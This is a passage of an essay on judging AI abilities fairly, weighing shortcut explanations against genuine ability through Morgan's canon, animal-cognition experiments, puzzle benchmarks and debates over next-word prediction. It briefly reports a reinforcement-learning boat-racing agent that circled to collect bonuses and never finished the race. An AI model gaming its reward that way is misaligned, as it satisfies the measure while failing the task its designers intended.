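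The difference between people and o3 could be smaller than it looks. People got 73% of the puzzles right, and about 7% of those right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, but the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19%. If all of those were also unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the puzzles as images, and nobody has tested whether they would use number tricks if they worked from the text.

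### Compared with which people?

Buckner thinks that critics of machines, like critics of animals, often use an inflated picture of human performance. He calls this *anthropofabulation*.

One of Buckner's examples is a network that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. It steered in tight circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Critics took such behaviour as a sign that networks don't understand the problems they are trained on. Buckner replies that people do the same thing. Players of *Fallout 4* found that they could earn experience points by building and dismantling copper statues, and did so for twelve hours at a stretch. We conclude that the game's designers set the rewards badly, not that the players misunderstood the game.

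This is a good reason not to infer a lack of understanding from the circling alone, and showing that people have the same fault makes the comparison fairer. But the players could presumably go back to the story if asked, and Buckner gives no evidence that the network could finish the race. A control would be to reward finishing instead of collecting bonuses and see how quickly the network adapts.

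Buckner also warns about words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics hold that a system has really learned something only if it can justify what it learned with something like a mathematical proof. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. Critics who keep tightening the definition can dismiss any success, which is the same problem as defenders excusing every failure.

### What a fair control includes

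Mitchell, who also worked on the puzzle study, takes six principles from research on babies and animals. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see machines as human, and design controls for explanations that compete with their own. They should vary the test items, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and analyse failures and take negative results seriously.

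A human baseline is important in several of her examples, though it isn't one of the six. In the study of analogies, people did about as well with the invented alphabets as with the ordinary one. Without that result, the models' lower scores might only have shown that the new problems were harder for everyone.

Mitchell's account of an experiment with babies shows why one variant isn't enough. In 2007, researchers showed babies a wooden circle with googly eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced at the top when it got help. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the shape that pushed the circle down.

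Hamlin, the lead researcher of the original study, replied that Scarf's version might have made it harder to see that the circle was trying to climb. That was a reasonable explanation for Scarf's result, but it couldn't explain why 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper when they repeated the original study in 2024 with many more babies.

Models also need repeated tests, because one failure on one puzzle is weak evidence about what a model can do. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

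Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, each with ten test grids. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These low scores don't by themselves show that the models seldom inferred the rule, because a model that always inferred it but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right on only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the puzzles.

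Errors can help distinguish slips from a missing rule. A model with the wrong rule should make the same kind of mistake on most of a puzzle's grids, while slips should be more scattered. Errors can also reveal a demand of the task that the testers hadn't noticed. On Beger and colleagues' text puzzles, o3 scored 80% at counting, compared with 61% for people, but 47% at tidying up a grid, compared with 89% for people. Counting puzzles often had a short answer, such as a single row, while tidying meant copying out the rest of the grid. Some of the difference may come from how much the model had to write.

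The same approach would help with the story about Sam. If a model makes most of its mistakes in the longest versions, whether or not the bag is transparent, the tester should try shorter ones before concluding that the model can't track what Sam believes.

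## May a shortcut be presumed until it is ruled out?

People usually form an opinion of a new model before anyone has tried the shorter stories, or any other control. They see it answer a hard question on the day it comes out, and the experiments that could explain the answer take months, if anyone runs them at all. Someone who presumes in the meantime that the model used a shortcut could be doing any of three things:

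1. testing the shortcut explanation first, before any more ambitious one;
2. putting the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, and not accepting the claim until they have ruled the shortcut out;
3. believing the shortcut explanation until someone refutes it.

Only the third is a standing default, but people who start from the second easily end up adopting it. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, finds both in psychologists' versions of Morgan's rule. What he calls the Restraining Canon forbids researchers to accept the higher explanation of a behaviour while a lower one is available, while the Conservative Canon requires them to accept the lower one. Morgan himself sometimes argued for one and sometimes for the other.

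One of Fitzpatrick's examples is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued that the results of experiments on animal metacognition (the ability to think about one's own thinking) all have simpler explanations. That would be a reason to stay undecided, but Carruthers concluded, at least provisionally, that the animals lack the ability. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because Carruthers treated the mere possibility of a simpler explanation as evidence for that explanation.

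A reason for one of the three presumptions may be no reason for the next. Suppose a hospital is considering a program that reads chest X-rays. The evidence so far makes it 70% likely that the program looks at the lungs and 30% likely that it recognises the scanner. Suppose also that relying on a program that recognises the scanner would do nine times as much harm as a sound program would do good. If p is the probability that the program is sound, the hospital should buy it only if

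p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

which means that p has to be above 90%. At 70% the hospital is right to wait, so the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. But the hospital would be wrong to believe that the program recognises the scanner, because it probably doesn't. Testing that explanation first needs even less support. If covering the lungs in a few hundred X-rays takes an afternoon, it would be worth doing even if the chance of a shortcut were only 5%.

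The burden of proof can also fall on whoever suspects a shortcut. Someone checking whether a model could break into a bank's computers would do more harm by missing a real ability than by crediting the model with one it doesn't have.

### Reasons for presuming a shortcut

An ordinary test score doesn't show whether a model has an ability or relies on a cue that runs through the whole dataset. This is one reason to be suspicious, and to withhold credit until someone has run a control. But it isn't a reason to believe that the model relies on the cue, because the score doesn't favour that explanation either.

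Simplicity bias is a better reason to expect a shortcut, but only where there is an actual cue that is both predictive and easy for that particular network to learn. If a source tag appears on a fifth of the horse pictures, it's fairly likely that a classifier uses it, even before anyone tests this by removing the tag. But the intended solution can also be the easier one, as it was for the small arithmetic models that learned to use their own written steps.

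People also seem to readily attribute minds to chatbots. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a nonzero chance of having conscious experiences. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Developers encourage such beliefs by making their systems humanlike.

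These figures don't show that people are wrong, and a cautious philosopher might also put the chance that a model is conscious above zero. The questions were about consciousness, and a model could be good at arithmetic without being conscious. The figures do suggest that a person's strong impression of talking to a mind is weak evidence of one. Such a bias in the observer is a reason to withhold judgement, but it isn't evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

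There are biases in the other direction too. People tend to regard human thought as exceptional and to rely on human advisers over algorithms that are just as good or better, as Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. Some people respond to the risk of seeing minds everywhere by demanding very strong evidence. Hussain and colleagues would rather specify which ability is in question and what evidence would demonstrate it.

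Morgan's argument from evolution might seem to give more support to a default. Philosophers have generally considered it fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober disagree, although their main goal isn't to defend the argument or the canon. Morgan assumed that the higher faculty never comes without the lower one. If so, the lower is at least as probable, but that doesn't show that the higher one is absent. Its absence may follow from his other assumption, that a new faculty has to bring a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces everything useful that the animal does, a higher one would have brought no advantage, so it probably didn't evolve.

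Shortcuts differ from lower faculties in that a network can have the ability without the shortcut. For example, a network that sorts stars from moons by shape needn't be able to sort them by position. But the need for an advantage has a rough counterpart in training. Learning the ability adds little if a cue already gives the right answer for every training example, but has an advantage if the cue often fails.

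The presumption of a shortcut should be stronger for a classifier trained on X-rays from one hospital than for a language model trained on very large and varied text, because fewer cues hold throughout varied data. This is only a tendency, since Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple rule even when more accurate ones were available.

### A contender, but not the default

Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, accepts the first presumption and rejects the third. She thinks researchers should consider associative learning as a possible explanation for every new report of intelligent behaviour in animals, but shouldn't assume it's the right one.

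Her main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues with six female chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee picked a coloured token from a bucket. If she picked one colour, she and a partner in the next enclosure each got a slice of banana, and if she picked the other, only she did. The chimpanzees more often picked the colour that fed both, but chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to each other's needs.

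Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. A chimpanzee hears the rustle just before she eats, so she may come to like the sound itself through Pavlovian conditioning. Feeding the partner produced a second rustle. When nobody was next door, there was no second rustle, so this explanation also predicts random choices in that condition.

Heyes doesn't conclude that the chimpanzees cared only about the noise. Researchers could test this by giving the partner unwrapped banana, or by playing a rustling sound beside an empty enclosure. A chimpanzee who wants to feed her partner should still do so in the first case and have no reason to prefer either colour in the second.

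She has a strong reason to take the associative explanation seriously. Researchers have found associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, and in honeybees, snails and flatworms. It also contributes to complicated human decisions, such as how far to trust someone's advice. But people also reason, so knowing that an animal can learn by association doesn't show that it did so in a particular case.

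Halina, citing Heyes, suggests a targeted use of the canon. If researchers know that a species has a simple capacity that could produce the behaviour, they should rule it out as the explanation before inferring a more sophisticated one. This burden of proof applies only where there is evidence for the simple capacity. The equivalent in machine learning would be to require a control when the data contain a known cue that the network is able to use.

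Halina also took part in a 2025 survey of over 200 comparative psychologists, led by Voudouris. The researchers still valued the canon but used it flexibly, and their views differed in some ways from those in the published literature. In particular, they didn't seem to think that the canon separates associative learning from cognition. Many philosophers argue that the canon holds back research, but that argument depends on what researchers believe and do, and some of the criticism may be aimed at a rule that few of them follow. However, a survey of opinions can't show how researchers treat the canon when they interpret their own experiments, and Halina calls for more research on that.

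### How common are shortcuts?

Researchers have found many shortcuts, but these cases don't show how common shortcuts are, because they come from results that someone chose to examine. If nine out of ten impressive results were known to depend on a shortcut, it would be reasonable to expect that the next one did too. Nobody knows the actual proportion, so the published cases don't by themselves justify presuming a shortcut in a new result.

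Suppose that 20 of 100 impressive results depend on a shortcut, so the true rate is 20%. Researchers examine the 25 results that look most suspicious and find shortcuts in 15 of them, a rate of 60%. If they publish only those 15 cases, readers will see a rate of 100%.

It's also unclear whether a rate of shortcut use should count models, cues or answers. The Fisher vector model used the source tag for some horse pictures and hurdles or riders for others. It would count once in a rate per model and at least twice in a rate per cue. In a rate per answer, its count would depend on how many pictures it would still have got right without those cues.

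More specific background knowledge is more useful. Fitzpatrick accepts that it can make a lower explanation more probable in a particular case. For instance, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition. Someone who learns that a COVID-19 classifier's positive and negative X-rays came from different sources also has good reason to suspect a shortcut before testing the classifier. That reason would not apply if all the X-rays came from one source.

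The Berliner who dismissed Hans in August 1904 had some knowledge of this kind. People knew that horses could follow a trainer's signals, and nobody had shown that a horse could do sums. According to Thomas, Morgan advised attributing behaviour to a process the animal is known to have when nobody knows whether it has a higher one. So the Berliner was entitled to doubt that Hans could calculate. He had less reason to be sure that the questioners were signalling to Hans, because expert trainers had watched for signals and found none.

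As evidence about machines accumulates, Morgan's advice gives less support to presuming a shortcut. He contrasted animals with our neighbours, who we know can act from higher or lower motives, so either might explain what they did. Once researchers have shown that some models have an ability, a new model of the same kind is more like the neighbour, because either the ability or a shortcut might explain its performance.

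### Is a shortcut like a null hypothesis?

In many experiments, researchers start from a *null hypothesis*, for example that a dog is choosing toys at random. They usually reject it if random choices would do as well as the dog did less than 5% of the time. In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, Dacey notes that people often interpret Morgan's canon similarly, treating the simplest explanation as the default, citing Andrews and Huss. Some critics would keep a default but choose it case by case, while Dacey argues against default models altogether.

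The comparison with null hypotheses is misleading because "the dog is answering at random" and "the dog is reading its owner" are different hypotheses. Hans's near-perfect score when his questioner could see the cards easily rules out random tapping, but it is no evidence against his having followed a cue. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that there is something to explain, but choosing between the explanations requires a control.

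A test can also fail to reject a null hypothesis because it is too small. Suppose a model answers 70% of one kind of two-choice question correctly, and a tester gives it ten of them. Under the usual significance threshold, it needs nine right to beat chance, and it will fall short about 85% of the time. A tester who treats "no ability" as the default would then keep that default, even though the test had little chance of overturning it.

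Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism. Researchers should endorse an explanation only if the evidence gives them reason to prefer it to the alternatives, whether higher or lower. If the evidence doesn't favour any explanation, they should stay neutral. Under this rule, researchers who claim an ability must still test for cues, but those who claim a cue also need evidence for it. Fitzpatrick also objects to the demand that researchers rule out every possible lower explanation, because scientists can almost never rule out every alternative to a hypothesis.

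He gives two reasons to think that defaults harm research. One is that nobody examines the default closely. Psychologists long assumed that association could explain a wide range of behaviour, while researchers such as Randy Gallistel argued that it couldn't even explain standard conditioning experiments. The same could happen with shortcuts. In the TORGO recordings, loudness looked like the obvious cue until Jouaiti and Ma tested it.

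The other reason is that a default may discourage people from pursuing bold ideas. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell each other where food is. A lower explanation was available all that time, that the bees followed the scent of those returning. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might not have made the discovery if he had accepted that explanation. That's hard to know, since a scientist can believe one explanation and still test another, but someone who accepts the scent explanation has less reason to spend decades checking it.

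A researcher who stays neutral still has to decide what to test next. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, which introduces a collection of papers on that dispute, recommends careful analysis of the two sides' positions and argues that general principles like Morgan's canon won't bring progress.

### Named and unnamed cues

Suppose a model with a certain ability would pass a control 90% of the time, while a model relying on a named cue would pass it 30%.

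| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability with the named cue | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90% | 30% | The ability, 3 to 1 |
| Fail | 10% | 70% | The cue, 7 to 1 |

If the model passes, a critic may reply that it must have used some other cue, without saying which. An unnamed cue fits a pass as well as the ability does, but the critic could have cited it just as easily after a failure. It makes no prediction, so neither result counts for or against it. If the critic had forecast even a 50% chance of passing, the pass would favor the ability over the unnamed cue by 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8 to 1.

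The critic may still be right that there is another cue. In the next example, the model passes two controls, one that removes only cue A and one that removes only cue B. A model that relies on the removed cue would pass each control 30% of the time, and any other model would pass 90% of the time.

| Explanation | At the start | After passing the first control | After passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
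| Ability | 40% | 46% | 55% |
| Cue A | 20% | 8% | 9% |
| Cue B | 20% | 23% | 9% |
| An unnamed cue | 20% | 23% | 27% |

The critic was at first 60% confident that the model was using some cue, and should now be only 45% confident. Answering each test the model passes with "another cue, then" hides that drop. But an unnamed cue is still half as likely as the ability, as it was at the start, so the probability that the model has the ability can't rise above about 67%, even if tests rule out every named cue.

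To make progress, the critic can name the cue, or the tester can find a control that removes many cues at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Pfungst did this with his cards, and Niven and Kao did it with their balanced test.

Gilestro, who studies insect cognition, describes the same habit in arguments about insects in *The Mimicry Trap*. In an experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee do it. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move. Bees copying the exact movement should have gone to the distant ball. Gilestro says people respond to such findings by insisting that some simple rule must explain them.

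He proposes asking critics of language models what result would change their minds. Their answer has to describe a test that someone could run, apply equally to people and animals, and stay fixed once the result is in. A critic can meet all three conditions and still propose a new cue each time a model passes. Testing one named cue after another is ordinary research, as long as the critic's confidence falls when a cue fails to explain the result.

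Defenders have the same problem when a model fails. If they name an obstacle, such as the way a program splits "strawberry" into chunks, researchers can remove it and repeat the test. Appealing to an unnamed obstacle weakens their case in a way they may not notice. To make the failure unsurprising, they have to suppose that even a model with the ability would often fail, perhaps 70% of the time. But such a model would pass only 30% of the time, the same as a model relying on the cue, so the earlier passes would no longer be evidence of the ability.

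The critic faces a matching limitation. If a model using the unnamed cue would pass 90% of the time, just like a model with the ability, then both would fail 10% of the time, and the critic can't treat a failure as evidence for that cue.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Some critics explain a language model's successes by how it works or how its developers trained it, without looking for a cue. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called such a model "just a statistical algorithm", and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who compared these systems to autocomplete. Hussain and colleagues use the name "Justaism" for such arguments, including the claim that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next word.

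According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an argument like this works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the deflationary one is better.

The first condition is harder to meet than it seems. Neurons firing can explain why someone reaches for a glass, and so can thirst. Most people accept both explanations. A critic who thinks a description of a model's calculations rules out reasoning has to explain why a description of the brain doesn't rule it out in people.

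A model could also predict the next word in many ways. After "2 + 2 =", the next word is the answer to a sum, so a model could predict it by adding. Othello-GPT only predicts the next move, but by changing its representation of the board, Li and colleagues showed that it uses that representation to make the prediction. Similarly, both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers only labelled pictures, and that description didn't show which one was relying on the source tag.

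When the explanations do compete, critics usually prefer the deflationary one because it assumes less. But parsimony can settle the choice only when the explanations are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that these aren't. Next-word prediction can explain any output after the fact. Whether a model passes or fails the story about Sam and the popcorn, it predicted the next word. The claim that the model can track beliefs at least predicts that it will do well on other stories that require tracking them.

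Critics might answer that their explanation does predict that the model will fail when someone changes the story slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model trained to predict words might do that, or it might learn to track beliefs.

Hussain and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a joke about evolution. By the same reasoning, people are "just next-child producers", because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. The human example shows that a simple goal can produce a complicated system. It doesn't show that predicting text has done so, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that our ancestors' world may have been a richer source than internet text.

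They also point out that the word "only" is usually wrong, because most current models are trained further with rewards for answers that people prefer or that meet a fixed rule. These models still produce one word at a time, but they no longer simply predict what a person would have written.

Another kind of argument is that a model couldn't have acquired an ability from its training, rather than that the ability isn't needed to explain its behavior. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text can't be grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write, or what they will prefer. This is only a possibility, but anyone who argues that the ability is impossible has to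 rule it out.

### What a model's training does explain

A deflationist's best reply is to argue that training makes the model's answers weaker evidence of the ability, and to give up the claim that training rules the ability out.

Suppose a child who can track beliefs gets the popcorn story right 90% of the time, and a child who can't gets it right 20% of the time. A right answer then favours the ability by 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5 to 1. A language model may have read thousands of similar stories, with their answers. If that would let it get this one right 80% of the time without tracking beliefs, a right answer favours the ability by only 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1 to 1.

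Hussain and colleagues and Gilestro both ask critics to judge people and machines by the same standard. The calculation meets that request, because it would apply equally to a child who had practised on thousands of these stories.

The reply also meets the two conditions better than "it only predicts the next word" does. It gives a source for the answer, familiar stories, and predicts that the model will do worse on stories unlike them. Hussain and colleagues do not object to research that uncovers particular weaknesses. One of their examples is work by McCoy and colleagues on how the problem models are trained to solve shapes their behaviour. For instance, a model shaped by predicting text might do worse when the right answer is an unusual string of words, even if the task is no harder.

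Because the reply makes predictions, it can be shown to be wrong. For example, the idea that Othello-GPT copied its training games failed when Li and colleagues tested the model on boards that no legal game could produce.

The reply is most convincing for reports of experience. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains in full how a model can produce such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the one that the model is conscious. How the model works may also matter more here. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend less on what a system is like inside, from "deep" ones, which depend on it more.

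New questions also help less here than with the popcorn story. A tester can write a story that defeats a particular rule, but for any question about pain, the model can draw on what people have written. If a model that feels nothing would describe pain just as well as one that feels it, the description favours neither explanation. Someone who already doubted that the model could feel pain has no reason to become more or less doubtful.
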